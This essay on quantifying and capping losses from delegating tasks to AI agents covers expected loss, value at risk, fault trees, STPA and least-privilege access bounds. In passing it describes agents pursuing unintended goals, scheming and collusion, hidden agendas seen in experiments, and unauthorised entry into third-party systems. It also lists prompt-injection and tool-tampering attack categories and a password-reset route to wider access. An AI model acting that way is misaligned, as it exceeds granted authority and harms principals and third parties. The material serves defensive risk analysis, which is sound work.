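# Bounding worst-case and expected loss from delegating tasks to autonomous agents

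## What delegation puts at risk and four ways to measure the loss

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to take actions such as making payments, changing code or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. The person or organisation that gives it a task is the principal. To do the task, the agent needs access to something the principal values, such as money, data, computer systems or the power to make commitments, and the principal bears the loss if things go wrong. Anyone who wants to limit that loss has to work out both the largest possible loss and the average loss. Knowing one gives very little information about the other.

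*The Insurer's Dilemma*, a fictional dialogue on Ozzie Gooen's Delegation Risk website, illustrates the difference between expected and worst-case loss. Alice wants to hire a financial analyst and asks Diana, who runs a small insurance firm, to cover any damage he does. If the analyst only makes errors, Diana puts the expected loss at $50,000 and the maximum at $100,000. If he is malicious, the expected loss is the same, but the maximum is $10 million. Diana's base premium is the expected loss times the share she covers. At 60% cover, the share in her worked example, the base premium would be $30,000 in both cases, but the largest claim would be $60,000 in the first and $6 million in the second. For the malicious analyst, she would cover a smaller share and cap her payout, leaving Alice with the rest of a very large loss. The analyst is human, but the same arithmetic applies to an autonomous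 agent.

### What the principal hands over

A woman who has to attend a conference asks an agent to book her flight and hotel, and connects it to her mailbox, calendar and credit card. Each action she has formally allowed, such as reading her mail or charging the card, is a permission, but the permissions don't determine what the agent will do with them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) describe delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task, and note that the agent also gets considerable discretion over how to do it, because people give instructions in loose everyday language. An instruction like "something near the venue" lets the agent choose the hotel, the fare class and the website. They also cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent rose from 27% in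 January 2025 to 39% in August.

The agent might buy a non-refundable fare for the wrong week, pay a deposit to a fraudulent booking page, or mail a scan of her passport to the wrong address. Each of these is a harm mode, a specific way delegated work can cause a loss. The exposure is the list of all harm modes, with the loss each could cause. Gooen's *Glossary* compares it to an attack surface, the security term for all the points where someone could get into a system. The list can be longer than the permissions suggest. For instance, access to a mailbox often includes access to the password-reset links that arrive there.

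In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) class a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outsider as irreversible, and a draft of an email as reversible. They also connect AI delegation to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which the person doing the work has different motives from the person who wanted it done. Most current agents, in their view, arguably have no hidden agenda, but a badly specified objective can cause similar trouble, and models have shown something like hidden agendas in controlled experiments. Motive matters a great deal for how likely a loss is but much less for how large it can get, since a card with $2,000 on it can lose no more than $2,000, whether through a blunder or malice.

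### Risk as a set of triplets

The exposure says what could happen and what it would cost, and leaves out how likely it is. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, whose examples come largely from nuclear power, put the missing part in. A risk analysis, they proposed, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole set:

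R = { (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) }, i = 1, 2, …, N

One triplet for the conference trip might be (non-refundable fare for the wrong week, 2%, $600). Kaplan and Garrick define the hazard as the set of pairs left when the probability is removed from every triplet. The hazard is almost the same as the exposure.

Kaplan and Garrick found the formula "risk is probability times consequence" misleading and preferred to say probability *and* consequence. For a single scenario, multiplying can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. For many scenarios, it yields the average damage, which hides how the damage is distributed. To show the distribution, they sort the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities from the worst one downwards. This produces a risk curve, which gives the chance of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. Where the probabilities are themselves uncertain, they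 ask for a family of such curves. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later concluded that even a curve is not always enough to capture a risk, and that only the complete set of triplets is. He also advised analysts to begin by writing down the scenario in which everything goes as planned. This is useful for delegation too, since a principal who has never said what a correct booking looks like will have trouble listing the incorrect ones.

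Critics of a large American study of reactor safety had argued that no list of accidents can be complete, because the possibilities are infinite and any analysis is finite, so the real worry is always the accident nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and added a category, "other", whose probability the analyst estimates from the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. They also noted that every alternative has the same gap (booking the trip by hand has unlisted failures too). The estimate seems more trustworthy for machines with long operating records than for an agent three months into its job, because three months without surprises is weak evidence. The category also does little to establish how large an unlisted loss could be.

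A principal who must choose between two agents, or decide whether to use one at all, cannot easily compare whole sets. Kaplan and Garrick accept that a set can be reduced to a single number, though this loses a great deal of information. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives a serious case for doing so. It treats delegation as a comparison of expected values and shows that a principal can rationally delegate a particular kind of work to an agent whose aims differ from hers, provided the agent is accurate enough or gives her access to better options. People do this when they use financial advisers whose interests differ from their own. The calculation requires knowing the gain as well as the loss, and it assumes that the principal cares only about the average.

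### Four measures of loss

Let L be the total loss over a stated period, in a stated unit, and let α be a small share of outcomes, here 5%.

Expected loss is the probability-weighted average. If each harm mode occurs at most once in the period and the damages simply add, then

E(L) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Gooen calls this sum "delegation risk." In the *Introduction* to his site, he argues that it lets people compare different delegates, but concedes that it is only as good as its estimates.

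Value at risk is a loss level that the actual loss exceeds only with a small stated probability:

VaR = the smallest amount v for which P(L > v) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the usual name is 95% value at risk. The measure comes from finance, where people often misdescribe it as the most a portfolio can lose in the worst 5% of cases. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, correct this: it is the *least* one can lose in those cases. They compare two portfolios of 1,000 euros each. In the worst 5% of cases the first always loses 100 euros, while the second loses anything from 100 euros upwards without limit, and both have a value at risk of 100 euros. Even official wording is slippery here. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, defines value at risk as a measure of the "worst expected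 loss" over a given horizon at a given confidence level, which runs together the worst case, the average and the threshold. (Value at risk has a further defect, that the figure for two positions together can exceed the sum of their separate figures.)

Expected shortfall looks past the threshold and averages the loss within the worst share of outcomes. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, give a formula that also works when losses come in lumps. Restated for losses, with v as the value at risk, it is

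ES = (1/α) × [ E(L; L ≥ v) − v × (P(L ≥ v) − α) ]

Here E(L; L ≥ v) is the part of the expected loss that comes from outcomes of v or more. If those outcomes have a combined probability above 5%, the second term removes the excess, so that the average covers exactly the worst 5%.

A worst-case bound is a figure B that the loss cannot exceed while stated conditions C hold, whatever the agent does:

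if C holds, then L ≤ B

A prepaid card with $2,000 on it bounds what the conference trip can cost through the card, provided the issuer enforces the balance and the agent cannot top it up. This bound does not cover losses involving the passport scan.

Diana gives no probabilities for her two scenarios. The simplest assumption is that each one costs either nothing or its maximum. An expected loss of $50,000 then requires a 50% chance of losing $100,000 in one scenario and a 0.5% chance of losing $10 million in the other.

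| | Analyst makes errors | Analyst is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the maximum loss | 50% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 95% value at risk | $100,000 | $0 |
| 95% expected shortfall | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Maximum loss | $100,000 | $10,000,000 |

On these assumptions, the malicious analyst is the safer of the two by value at risk, because his disaster has a probability below 5% and so falls entirely beyond the threshold. Expected shortfall includes the disaster because it averages losses over the worst 5% of cases. One tenth of those cases cost $10 million and the rest cost nothing.

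All four measures need a time period. This is easy to forget with a bound, but a card limit of $500 a day permits $15,000 in a 30-day month. The measures also need a unit, and dollars are not always enough. Kaplan's example of a fire lists $100,000 of damage beside two injuries, environmental problems and embarrassment, and Kaplan and Garrick allow the consequence to have several dimensions for this reason. A principal can measure each dimension separately or put a price on all of them, but pricing them hides a judgement inside the number. The unit should also make clear whose loss it is. In another of Diana's examples, Alice loses $800,000 and the insurance pays up to its cap of $500,000, so her residual loss, which is what remains after reversal, recovery and compensation, is $300,000.

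Expected loss, value at risk and expected shortfall all need probabilities. For the last two, a probability for each harm mode is not enough, because they also depend on how often several modes occur in the same period. A worst-case bound needs no probabilities, but it does need conditions that hold, and these can be just as hard to find.

### A research assistant in numbers

The overview page of Gooen's site, *Delegation Risk*, works through an example of an AI research assistant with three parts. A coordinator distributes the work, a summarizer reads papers, and a deployer puts code into use. Together, the three parts have six harm modes.

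| Part | Harm mode | Probability | Damage | Probability × damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | Misrepresents a paper's findings | 0.02 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summarizer | Leaks proprietary data | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Deployer | Deploys buggy code | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Misroutes a task | 0.01 | $2,000 | $20 |
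| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.005 | $100,000 | $500 |

These figures illustrate how the measures behave and are not evidence of how often real agents fail. According to *About This Site*, Gooen wrote the documentation over a few days with substantial help from Anthropic's language model Claude, has not validated the numbers, and warns that some details may be hallucinated.

The last column adds up to $1,770. This is a plain sum and does not use the framework's rule for multiplying trust scores along a chain of agents. Gooen compares it with a budget of $2,000 a month, so the probabilities have to be monthly, although the table does not give the period. On that reading, the assistant is $230 under budget. If the probabilities applied to each task instead, and the assistant did 40 tasks a month, the expected monthly loss would be $70,800. The table does not establish whether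 the budget is sensible. Kaplan and Garrick insist that a risk is acceptable only together with the benefits that come with it, and the table has no column for benefits.

For the other measures, assume that the six modes are independent and that each occurs at most once a month. Four of them cost $20,000 or more. The chance that a month passes without any of the four is

0.999 × 0.95 × 0.9999 × 0.995 = 0.9442

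so 5.58% of months bring a loss of at least $20,000. That is more than 5%, and the 95% value at risk therefore cannot be lower than $20,000. Nor is it higher. Months in which buggy code is the only mishap account for 4.82% of all months, which leaves 0.76% with a loss above $20,000. The 95% value at risk is exactly $20,000. At 99% it is still $20,000, and at 99.5% it jumps to $100,000.

The expected shortfall takes three steps:

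1. Months with losses below $20,000 contribute 0.9442 × ($100 + $20) = $113 to the expected loss. The remaining $1,657 comes from months at or above $20,000.
2. Those months make up 5.58% of the total, which is 0.58 percentage points too many. Removing the excess at $20,000 apiece takes off 0.00579 × $20,000 = $116 and leaves $1,541.
3. Dividing by 0.05 gives $30,818, or about $31,000.

The correction in the second step matters here. The Basel Committee defines expected shortfall as the average of all losses *exceeding* the value at risk, which gives the same answer as the corrected calculation when losses vary smoothly. Applied literally to this table, that definition would average only the worst 0.76% of months and give about $91,000.

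The largest single loss is the $1,000,000 for malicious code. That entry supplies less than 6% of the expected loss and 85% of the total damage on the list. All six modes together cost

$5,000 + $50,000 + $20,000 + $1,000,000 + $2,000 + $100,000 = $1,177,000

If the six modes were independent, this would happen about once in 200 trillion months. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and an intruder who took over the coordinator could set off several of the modes in one afternoon. The expected loss would remain $1,770 however the modes depended on one another, as long as their separate probabilities stayed the same, but the expected shortfall would change. It would reach its maximum of $1,770 / 0.05 = $35,400 if all the losses fell within the same worst 5% of months.

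The $1,177,000 is the largest loss that can be calculated from the table. It is a worst-case bound only if the list of modes is complete, no mode occurs more than once in a month, and each damage figure is a maximum rather than a typical amount. The table doesn't establish any of these conditions.

Gooen then adds a verifier, a program that checks code before release and catches 99% of malicious deployments. The contribution of malicious code falls from $100 to $1, and he gives the new total as $671. This looks like a slip, since $1,770 − $99 is $1,671. The lower figure is correct only if the verifier also removes the whole $1,000 for buggy code, which the revised table does not claim. The two readings differ in more than the total:

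| Per month | No verifier | Catches 99% of malicious code | Also stops all buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1,770 | $1,671 | $671 |
| 95% value at risk | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 95% expected shortfall | $30,800 | $28,900 | $13,400 |
| Largest single loss | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| All listed losses together | $1,177,000 | $1,177,000 | $1,157,000 |

In the last column, the value at risk drops to zero because fewer than 4% of months now bring any loss. A principal who watched only that figure would think the danger had gone, even though there was still a one-in-a-million chance each month of losing $1,000,000.

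The slip also affects a comparison with nuclear power. Gooen takes a plant with a one-in-a-million chance per year of a core accident costing $10 billion, an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and finds the research assistant roughly comparable at about $8,000. That figure is twelve times $671, but it should be twelve times $1,671, or about $20,000, which is twice the figure for the plant. Even with the right total, the comparison equates a $1 million accident with a $10 billion one, the kind of equivalence Kaplan and Garrick objected to.

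## Listing the ways delegated work can fail

Every figure for the research assistant depends on the table listing the right six harm modes. If it omits one, the true expected loss is higher by an unknown amount, and the largest loss may be higher too. Engineers have methods for finding harm modes, most of them older than AI agents. They can start from causes and work out what each could lead to, or start from what the principal could lose and work out what would have to happen first.

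An online shop that lets an agent answer customers and issue refunds would search forward by considering four kinds of cause. The agent may make an error, such as entering $480 instead of $48. It may misread an instruction, so that "refund anyone affected by the delay" reaches people whose parcels came on time. It may pursue another goal, such as closing as many complaints as possible by paying customers to drop them. Or an outsider may manipulate it, for instance with text in a complaint form that the agent mistakes for an instruction from the shop. Searching backward, the shop would list the money in its refund account, its customer records, the availability of its payment system, and the promises the agent can make in its name.

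Gooen's *Glossary* sorts causes into accidents, such as bugs and hallucinations, and defection, such as scheming and collusion. Gooen expects accidents to become rarer as systems grow more capable, while defection may become more dangerous. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that fail "incompetently" from those that fail "competently". Manipulation deserves its own heading because an agent with no aims of its own may competently carry out an outsider's plan, which doesn't fit neatly into either pair of categories.

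### Failure mode and effects analysis

The standard forward method is failure mode and effects analysis. The analyst divides the work into steps, asks how each step could fail, and traces the consequences. For example, an agent handling a refund has to look up the order. If it opens the order of another customer with the same surname, the shop refunds the wrong amount and may reveal what the other customer bought. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, used this method with colleagues across the company to produce the *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*.

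In the traditional version, the analyst also gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, for frequency of occurrence, and for how easily it would escape detection. Multiplying them gives the risk priority number, and the team works down from the highest. This looks like probability times damage, but the scores are ordinal. They put failures in order without fixing the distances between them, so an 8 for severity can be a thousand times as bad as a 4. Suppose the shop has defined its scales like this:

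| | Small overpayment | Leak of the customer file |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4 ($100) | 8 ($100,000) |
| Occurrence | 8 (1 case in 100) | 4 (1 case in 10,000) |
| Detection | 5 (checks miss 50%) | 4 (checks miss 40%) |
| Risk priority number | 160 | 128 |
| Expected loss per case | $0.50 | $4.00 |

The risk priority number ranks the overpayment first, although the leak costs eight times as much on average. If the shop had given the $100,000 severity level a 10 instead of an 8, the levels would be in the same order, but both failures would score 160. Even if every step on the scales stood for the same multiple, such as ten times the damage, the scores would be logarithms, and the analyst would have to add them instead of multiplying. A risk priority number can help a team decide what to look at first, but it has no unit, so a principal can't add it to other losses or compare it with an insurance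 premium.

### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes one loss at the top, such as "the shop pays a $1,000 refund it does not owe", and works backward, listing below it the events that could produce it. Any one event under an OR gate is enough, while all the events under an AND gate have to happen. Suppose refunds above $200 need an employee's approval. The false refund then happens only if the agent requests it AND the employee approves it, OR if a thief gets the login to the payment system and bypasses both.

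The gates also show how to combine probabilities. If the agent makes a bad request in 1 case out of 1,000 and employees miss 1 bad request in 10, the AND branch has a probability of 1 in 10,000, provided the two failures are independent. They may well not be, because an employee who sees only the agent's summary of a case will tend to be wrong whenever the agent is. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) therefore recommends writing approval prompts from the underlying tool calls rather than from the agent's description.

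### STPA applied to a refund

Failure mode analysis and fault trees mostly look for something that breaks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, notes that accidents can also come from interactions among controllers when every component works as designed. System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT, is meant to catch these as well. The analyst names the losses to avoid, draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, and then asks how each control action could be unsafe. There are four ways: the controller fails to act when it should, acts when it should not, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or goes on too long. For the action "issue a refund", they give these harm modes:

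| Type of unsafe action | Harm modes for "issue a refund" |
|---|---|
| Not issued when needed | A customer returns the goods and gets nothing. The shop loses the customer and may owe bank fees for a disputed charge. |
| Issued when it should not be | The agent refunds a purchase that nobody returned, pays the wrong amount, pays the wrong person, or pays a second time after a connection error. |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before the goods arrive, or after the customer's bank has already reversed the charge, so the shop pays twice. |
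| Stopped too soon or continued too long | During a product recall, the agent stops after 600 of 1,000 refunds. A monthly credit for a faulty service continues after the repair. |

A single card refund is over in a moment, so the last row applies only when the agent pays in batches or instalments.

The analyst then looks for reasons. Suppose the warehouse software marks a parcel as received once someone scans the label, the agent refunds any parcel marked as received, and the payment system pays whatever the agent requests. All three work as designed, but a customer who sends back an empty box still gets a refund. The analyst can find this problem by asking what information the agent receives about the parcel, whereas a search for broken parts could easily miss it.

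A refund the agent fails to issue is also easy to leave off a list of failures, because the agent did nothing. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) counts it as a loss in a simulated customer-service desk. Otherwise, a system that blocked every request would look like the safest.

### Chen's seven classes of action

Going through every action this way takes time, and an agent may have dozens of tools. Chen offers a quicker method, in which software between the agent and its tools sorts each proposed action into one of seven classes. The software works through yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and the first "yes" determines the class. The answers come from the action's technical specification, and the agent's own account of what it is doing doesn't affect them.

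| Question, in order | Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind an outside party the system does not control? | External commit | Email a customer | Pass it to a human operator and pause |
| Does it move money above a set cap? | Monetary high | Issue a refund | Draft it for human approval |
| Does it move money up to the cap? | Monetary low | Issue a coupon | Carry it out |
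| Does it overwrite or remove data irreversibly? | Destructive | Delete a database table | Record the proposal in a log |
| Does it overwrite or remove data reversibly? | Modify write | Change an address | Work out the change and record it without making it |
| Does it only add data? | Additive write | Save an internal note | Carry it out |
| None of these | Read only | View an order | Carry it out and count it against a separate limit on reading |

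The safe default is what the system does when it will not release an action, and Chen also prices each action against it. Outside commitments come first because nobody can unilaterally reverse an obligation to a third party, and Chen holds that no budget can price such a reversal. The cap on small payments is fixed in advance for each field of use and doesn't rise with the budget, so a large refund can't count as a small one just because plenty of money is left.

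The classes are a good first pass over an agent's tools, but assigning an action to a class takes some judgment. Chen's table of examples lists booking a flight under "monetary high", while the discussion of the airline results treats it as an "external commit". Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether a booking binds the airline.

Sorting actions one at a time also misses losses that build up across several actions. In Chen's own stress tests, the software held back a $500 refund but let through ten $50 coupons. Chen fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer over a period. The sorting still misses privacy losses, because an agent that reads the whole customer file changes nothing and the action counts as read-only. Chen leaves the pricing of lost privacy to future work and also excludes stolen credentials.

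### Lists made for agents

A principal can start from the lists of agent failures that several groups have published. Some rely mainly on expert judgment, such as the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software security problems. Microsoft reports that two members of its AI red team served on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's work on agents, so any agreement between the OWASP and Microsoft lists is weaker evidence than agreement between independent lists would be. A top ten also leaves out failures that were judged lower priority.

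Microsoft had published lists for older AI systems since 2019, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The agent list of April 2025 drew on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling and some early experience, and much of it was prediction. A year of attacks on deployed systems then confirmed some of the predictions and falsified others. In June 2026 Microsoft added seven categories:

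- tampering with the plugins and tool descriptions an agent relies on
- instructions that quietly redirect its goal
- agents that claim false permissions to other agents
- hidden instructions in what an agent sees on a screen
- misleading data planted early in a long session
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of the system's internal workings

Others started from records of what agents had done. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts read 150 transcripts from five multi-agent systems. They noted failures without a preset list and stopped when further reading revealed no new kinds. The resulting list, MAST, groups 14 failure modes under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work. Three annotators labelled transcripts independently and revised the definitions until their agreement reached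 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to make the list. These scores are good evidence that people can apply the labels consistently, but weaker evidence that the list is complete, which the paper does not claim.

The most common failure mode in MAST is repeating a step, accounting for 15.7% of the failures found in 1,642 runs. A mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action is second, at 13.2%. These are shares of failures, so they can't be used as the probability that a task goes wrong. The runs also used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer ones have long since replaced. More importantly for a principal, a failure here means that the agents did not complete their task, which may or may not cause a loss. Repeating a step can waste a few cents of computing or pay a refund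 twice. Someone still has to work out which of MAST's failure modes are harm modes for a particular job.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, built a wider list of 65 failure types. They started with 397 failures described in research papers, then tried the list on 1,196 from GitHub and added types for recurring failures that didn't fit. By their own mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST, partly because MAST covers agents working together and many of the GitHub failures don't involve coordination. Failures of outside tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases and 2.8% of those in the papers. Badly formatted input accounted for 65 GitHub cases and none in the papers, so a list based only on the research literature would have omitted it.

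### Can a list be complete?

Kaplan and Garrick's critics said that no list of reactor accidents could be complete, and the history of the agent lists partly supports their objection. Microsoft needed seven new categories after about a year, even though its first list came from a systematic method and many experts. New settings also bring new failures. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found 20 failure modes in more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different principals, such as a buyer and a seller. In one, a price ceiling or a required approval disappears or changes as one agent passes a task to another. They say that their list is not exhaustive.

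The most direct test of completeness so far is more encouraging. After freezing their list, Li and colleagues coded 69 failures from 12 studies that appeared between July 2025 and September 2026. All but one, "context collapse", fitted an existing type. This result probably overstates the list's completeness somewhat. All 69 failures came from research papers, although the earlier surprises had come from GitHub. The 65 types also include general codes for failures whose exact mechanism is unclear, which makes a match easier. Still, the list is a good place to start.

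A better reply to the objection is that a principal who searches backward has to list every asset, but not every cause of loss. Suppose the shop's refund account holds $5,000, and the agent can neither overdraw it nor top it up. Then, as with the prepaid card, no more than $5,000 can leave that account, even through a cause nobody has thought of. The shop can also count its accounts, databases and logins, whereas the possible causes are endless. I think this reply is right as far as it goes, and it explains why limits on access can work without a complete theory of how agents fail.

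The reply fails where the principal doesn't know what the agent can reach. The principal needs to know the agent's effective authority, which is everything it can actually bring about, including through credentials it finds and systems that act on its requests. For instance, an agent with access to the mailbox from the conference trip can use password-reset links to get into accounts that nobody listed. Its reach grows further if other agents carry out its requests without checking who authorised them. Shekkizhar and colleagues point to recent incidents in which agents entered third-party systems without authorisation while pursuing their tasks.

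Listing the assets an agent can reach also doesn't bound harm to third parties. The balance of a refund account limits how much the agent can pay out of it, but a promise to customers has no such limit. If the agent announces that the shop will replace every unit it has ever sold, the cost depends on how many customers hold the shop to it. If the agent leaks the customer file, the harm falls first on the customers, and courts and regulators decide how much of it the shop is liable for. The list also doesn't bound losses from inaction, because the cost of a refund that never went out depends on how much the shop relies on the agent, not on what the agent can reach.

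A residual entry for "everything else" helps to keep these gaps visible. Kaplan and Garrick's category "other" covered the whole list, but a principal learns more from a separate entry for each thing that could be lost:

| What could be lost | Harm modes found so far | Largest loss from everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Refund account | Overpayment, duplicate refund, fraud | $5,000, the balance |
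| Customer records | Wrong order opened, customer file leaked | No figure from access alone |
| Payment system | Repeated requests overload it | Lost sales for as long as the outage lasts |
| Promises to customers | Unauthorised offer | No known ceiling |

Losses from the listed and unlisted harm modes come out of the same balance, so the $5,000 in the top row is not an extra loss. The entry for promises has no number because the shop has no bound on that loss, and a guess would hide this. The shop could get a bound by removing the agent's power to make offers.

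When a failure is recorded under the entry, the principal should find out what happened and give the new harm mode its own row. Li and colleagues similarly have coders revisit their general codes when logs, comments or fixes reveal a concrete mechanism. Even so, 6.4% of the GitHub failures they studied stayed under the general code for problems that arose outside the agent.

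## Capping the loss by limiting what the agent can reach

The shop can cap its losses from the refund account, but not the cost of promises to customers. Security engineers base an approach on this difference. They assume an agent may do anything its access allows, work out what that would cost, and reduce the access until the principal can afford the loss.

An engineer who makes this assumption may well believe the agent is reliable, but the bound doesn't depend on that belief or on any estimate of how often the agent fails.

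With this approach, the principal also needs to trust only software that people know how to check. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a design that treats the language model, everything it reads, and the planner (the part of the agent that chooses its actions) as potentially hostile. The principal trusts only a few conventional components, chiefly the program that issues credentials and the access checks on the resources themselves. It is much easier to verify that a payment system enforces a $5,000 limit than that a language model will never try to exceed it.

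### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on shared computers, gives the classic statement of this approach. Its principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. At an airline, for example, a reservation agent might make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while only the boarding agent can print the full passenger list. The principle covers mistakes as well as malice. Saltzer and Schroeder write that it primarily "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error".

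Two of their other principles help bound the loss. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Without it, limiting one route does little, because the agent can take another. Fail-safe defaults require the system to refuse access unless someone has granted it. A mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, and people soon complain, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed for a long time.

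Least privilege becomes harder to apply when one program acts for another. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory to record statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it destroyed the billing information.

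Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user who wants output saved somewhere has to hand over a capability for that place, which he can't do unless he has one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

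An agent that handles complaints is in much the same position as the compiler, because it has the shop's permission to pay refunds and takes requests from strangers. Tomašev and colleagues give this problem as a reason for tight controls on agents in areas such as healthcare. An agent can also cause losses through another program's permissions. If the shop's accounting program pays every invoice saved to a certain folder, an agent that can only save files there can still cause payments.

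### Permission and authority

The agent's permissions don't include making payments, yet it can cause them. The computer scientist Mark Miller distinguished permission from authority for such cases. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), which Miller co-wrote, traces the informal definitions to his thesis and proposes formal ones for a small programming language. In an online discussion, Karp (2026) gave the example of someone who has permission to call a service. If the service updates a database in response, the caller has the authority to make that update.

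A principal can read an agent's permissions off a list, but the agent's authority also depends on how other programs behave. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, criticise earlier analyses for considering only the access graph, which shows who holds which rights. A program that stands between the agent and an asset can widen the agent's authority, as the compiler did for its user, or narrow it. If a refund service pays only to the card that bought the goods, an agent that must use the service can't send money to a stranger, even though the account behind the service could be used to do so.

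Drossopoulou and colleagues distinguish between current and eventual bounds on what an agent can reach. A worst-case estimate must use the eventual bound, because an agent can gain access over time. An agent with no access to the shop's supplier account at 9 a.m. may have it by noon, after using a password-reset link.

### Working out the bound

A principal can turn all this into a figure in six steps.

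1. **List every credential and tool.** This includes saved passwords, access tokens and open sessions, whether or not the task needs them.
2. **Follow each one to everything it can reach.** If the search turns up another credential, follow that as well, and stop when a full round adds nothing new. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the search with a man named O'Hara and a file. One has to ask whether O'Hara can open the file, whether he can change who may open it, whether he can change who may change that, and so on. An agent that can edit its own spending limit doesn't have one.
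3. **Value each asset.** The figure should be the most the principal could lose, and an asset that three tools can reach still counts once.
4. **Subtract only the recovery that the agent can't prevent.** A backup counts if the agent has no means of deleting it. A payment that the shop might get back by arguing with the recipient doesn't count. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, has no built-in way to claw money back.
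5. **Apply the caps that something outside the agent enforces.** An instruction to "spend no more than $5,000 a day" is only text for the model to read. A limit in the payment system is a cap, for the payments that go through that system. AP2 does offer something here, a signed mandate that authorises an agent to spend, and Tomašev and colleagues note that the budget in it puts a ceiling on the loss.
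6. **Add what the principal could owe to others.** If nobody can put a ceiling on this, the total has no ceiling.

For assets worth vᵢ, with guaranteed recovery rᵢ, caps cᵢ and liability to others H, the bound is

B = Σ min(vᵢ − rᵢ, cᵢ) + H

Suppose the shop stops using a separate refund account and pays refunds from its main account, which holds $60,000. The agent also has access to the order database and the shop's mailbox.

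| Asset the agent can reach | Largest loss | Sure recovery | Cap for the day | Counts towards the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main account | $60,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Order database | $30,000 | $28,000 from a backup with a separate login | None | $2,000 |
| Supplier account, through a password reset | $8,000 credit limit | $0 | None | $8,000 |
| Total before liability to others | | | | $15,000 |

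The largest item comes from the mailbox, even though nobody gave the agent permission to order from suppliers. If the agent could also delete the backup, the total would rise to $43,000.

### How fast the money can go

A balance is a limit on the whole loss. Where the balance is large, the loss may depend mainly on how long the agent can continue before someone stops it:

largest loss = loss per action × actions per hour × hours until revocation

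The shop lets the agent pay refunds of up to $200 without an employee's approval. If it pays 30 an hour, and nobody notices for 8 hours that they are all wrong, the shop loses

$200 × 30 × 8 = $48,000

This is a worst-case bound only if each of the three numbers is a maximum. The approval rule enforces the $200 maximum, but 30 an hour may only be the rate at which customers usually write in, and a program can pay refunds much faster. At one refund a second, the $60,000 would be gone in five minutes, long before anyone looked. The shop therefore also needs to limit the refund rate.

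The 8-hour figure is the hardest to defend because it depends on when someone notices the problem. If the trouble starts at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed. The formula then gives $378,000, although the account is empty after ten hours. Revoking access also takes time after someone decides to do it. Parkinson and colleagues note that systems may keep copies of a credential and that requests already under way will still go through. Saltzer and Schroeder also observed that cutting off access at once can badly disrupt legitimate work, while letting the user finish may be unacceptable.

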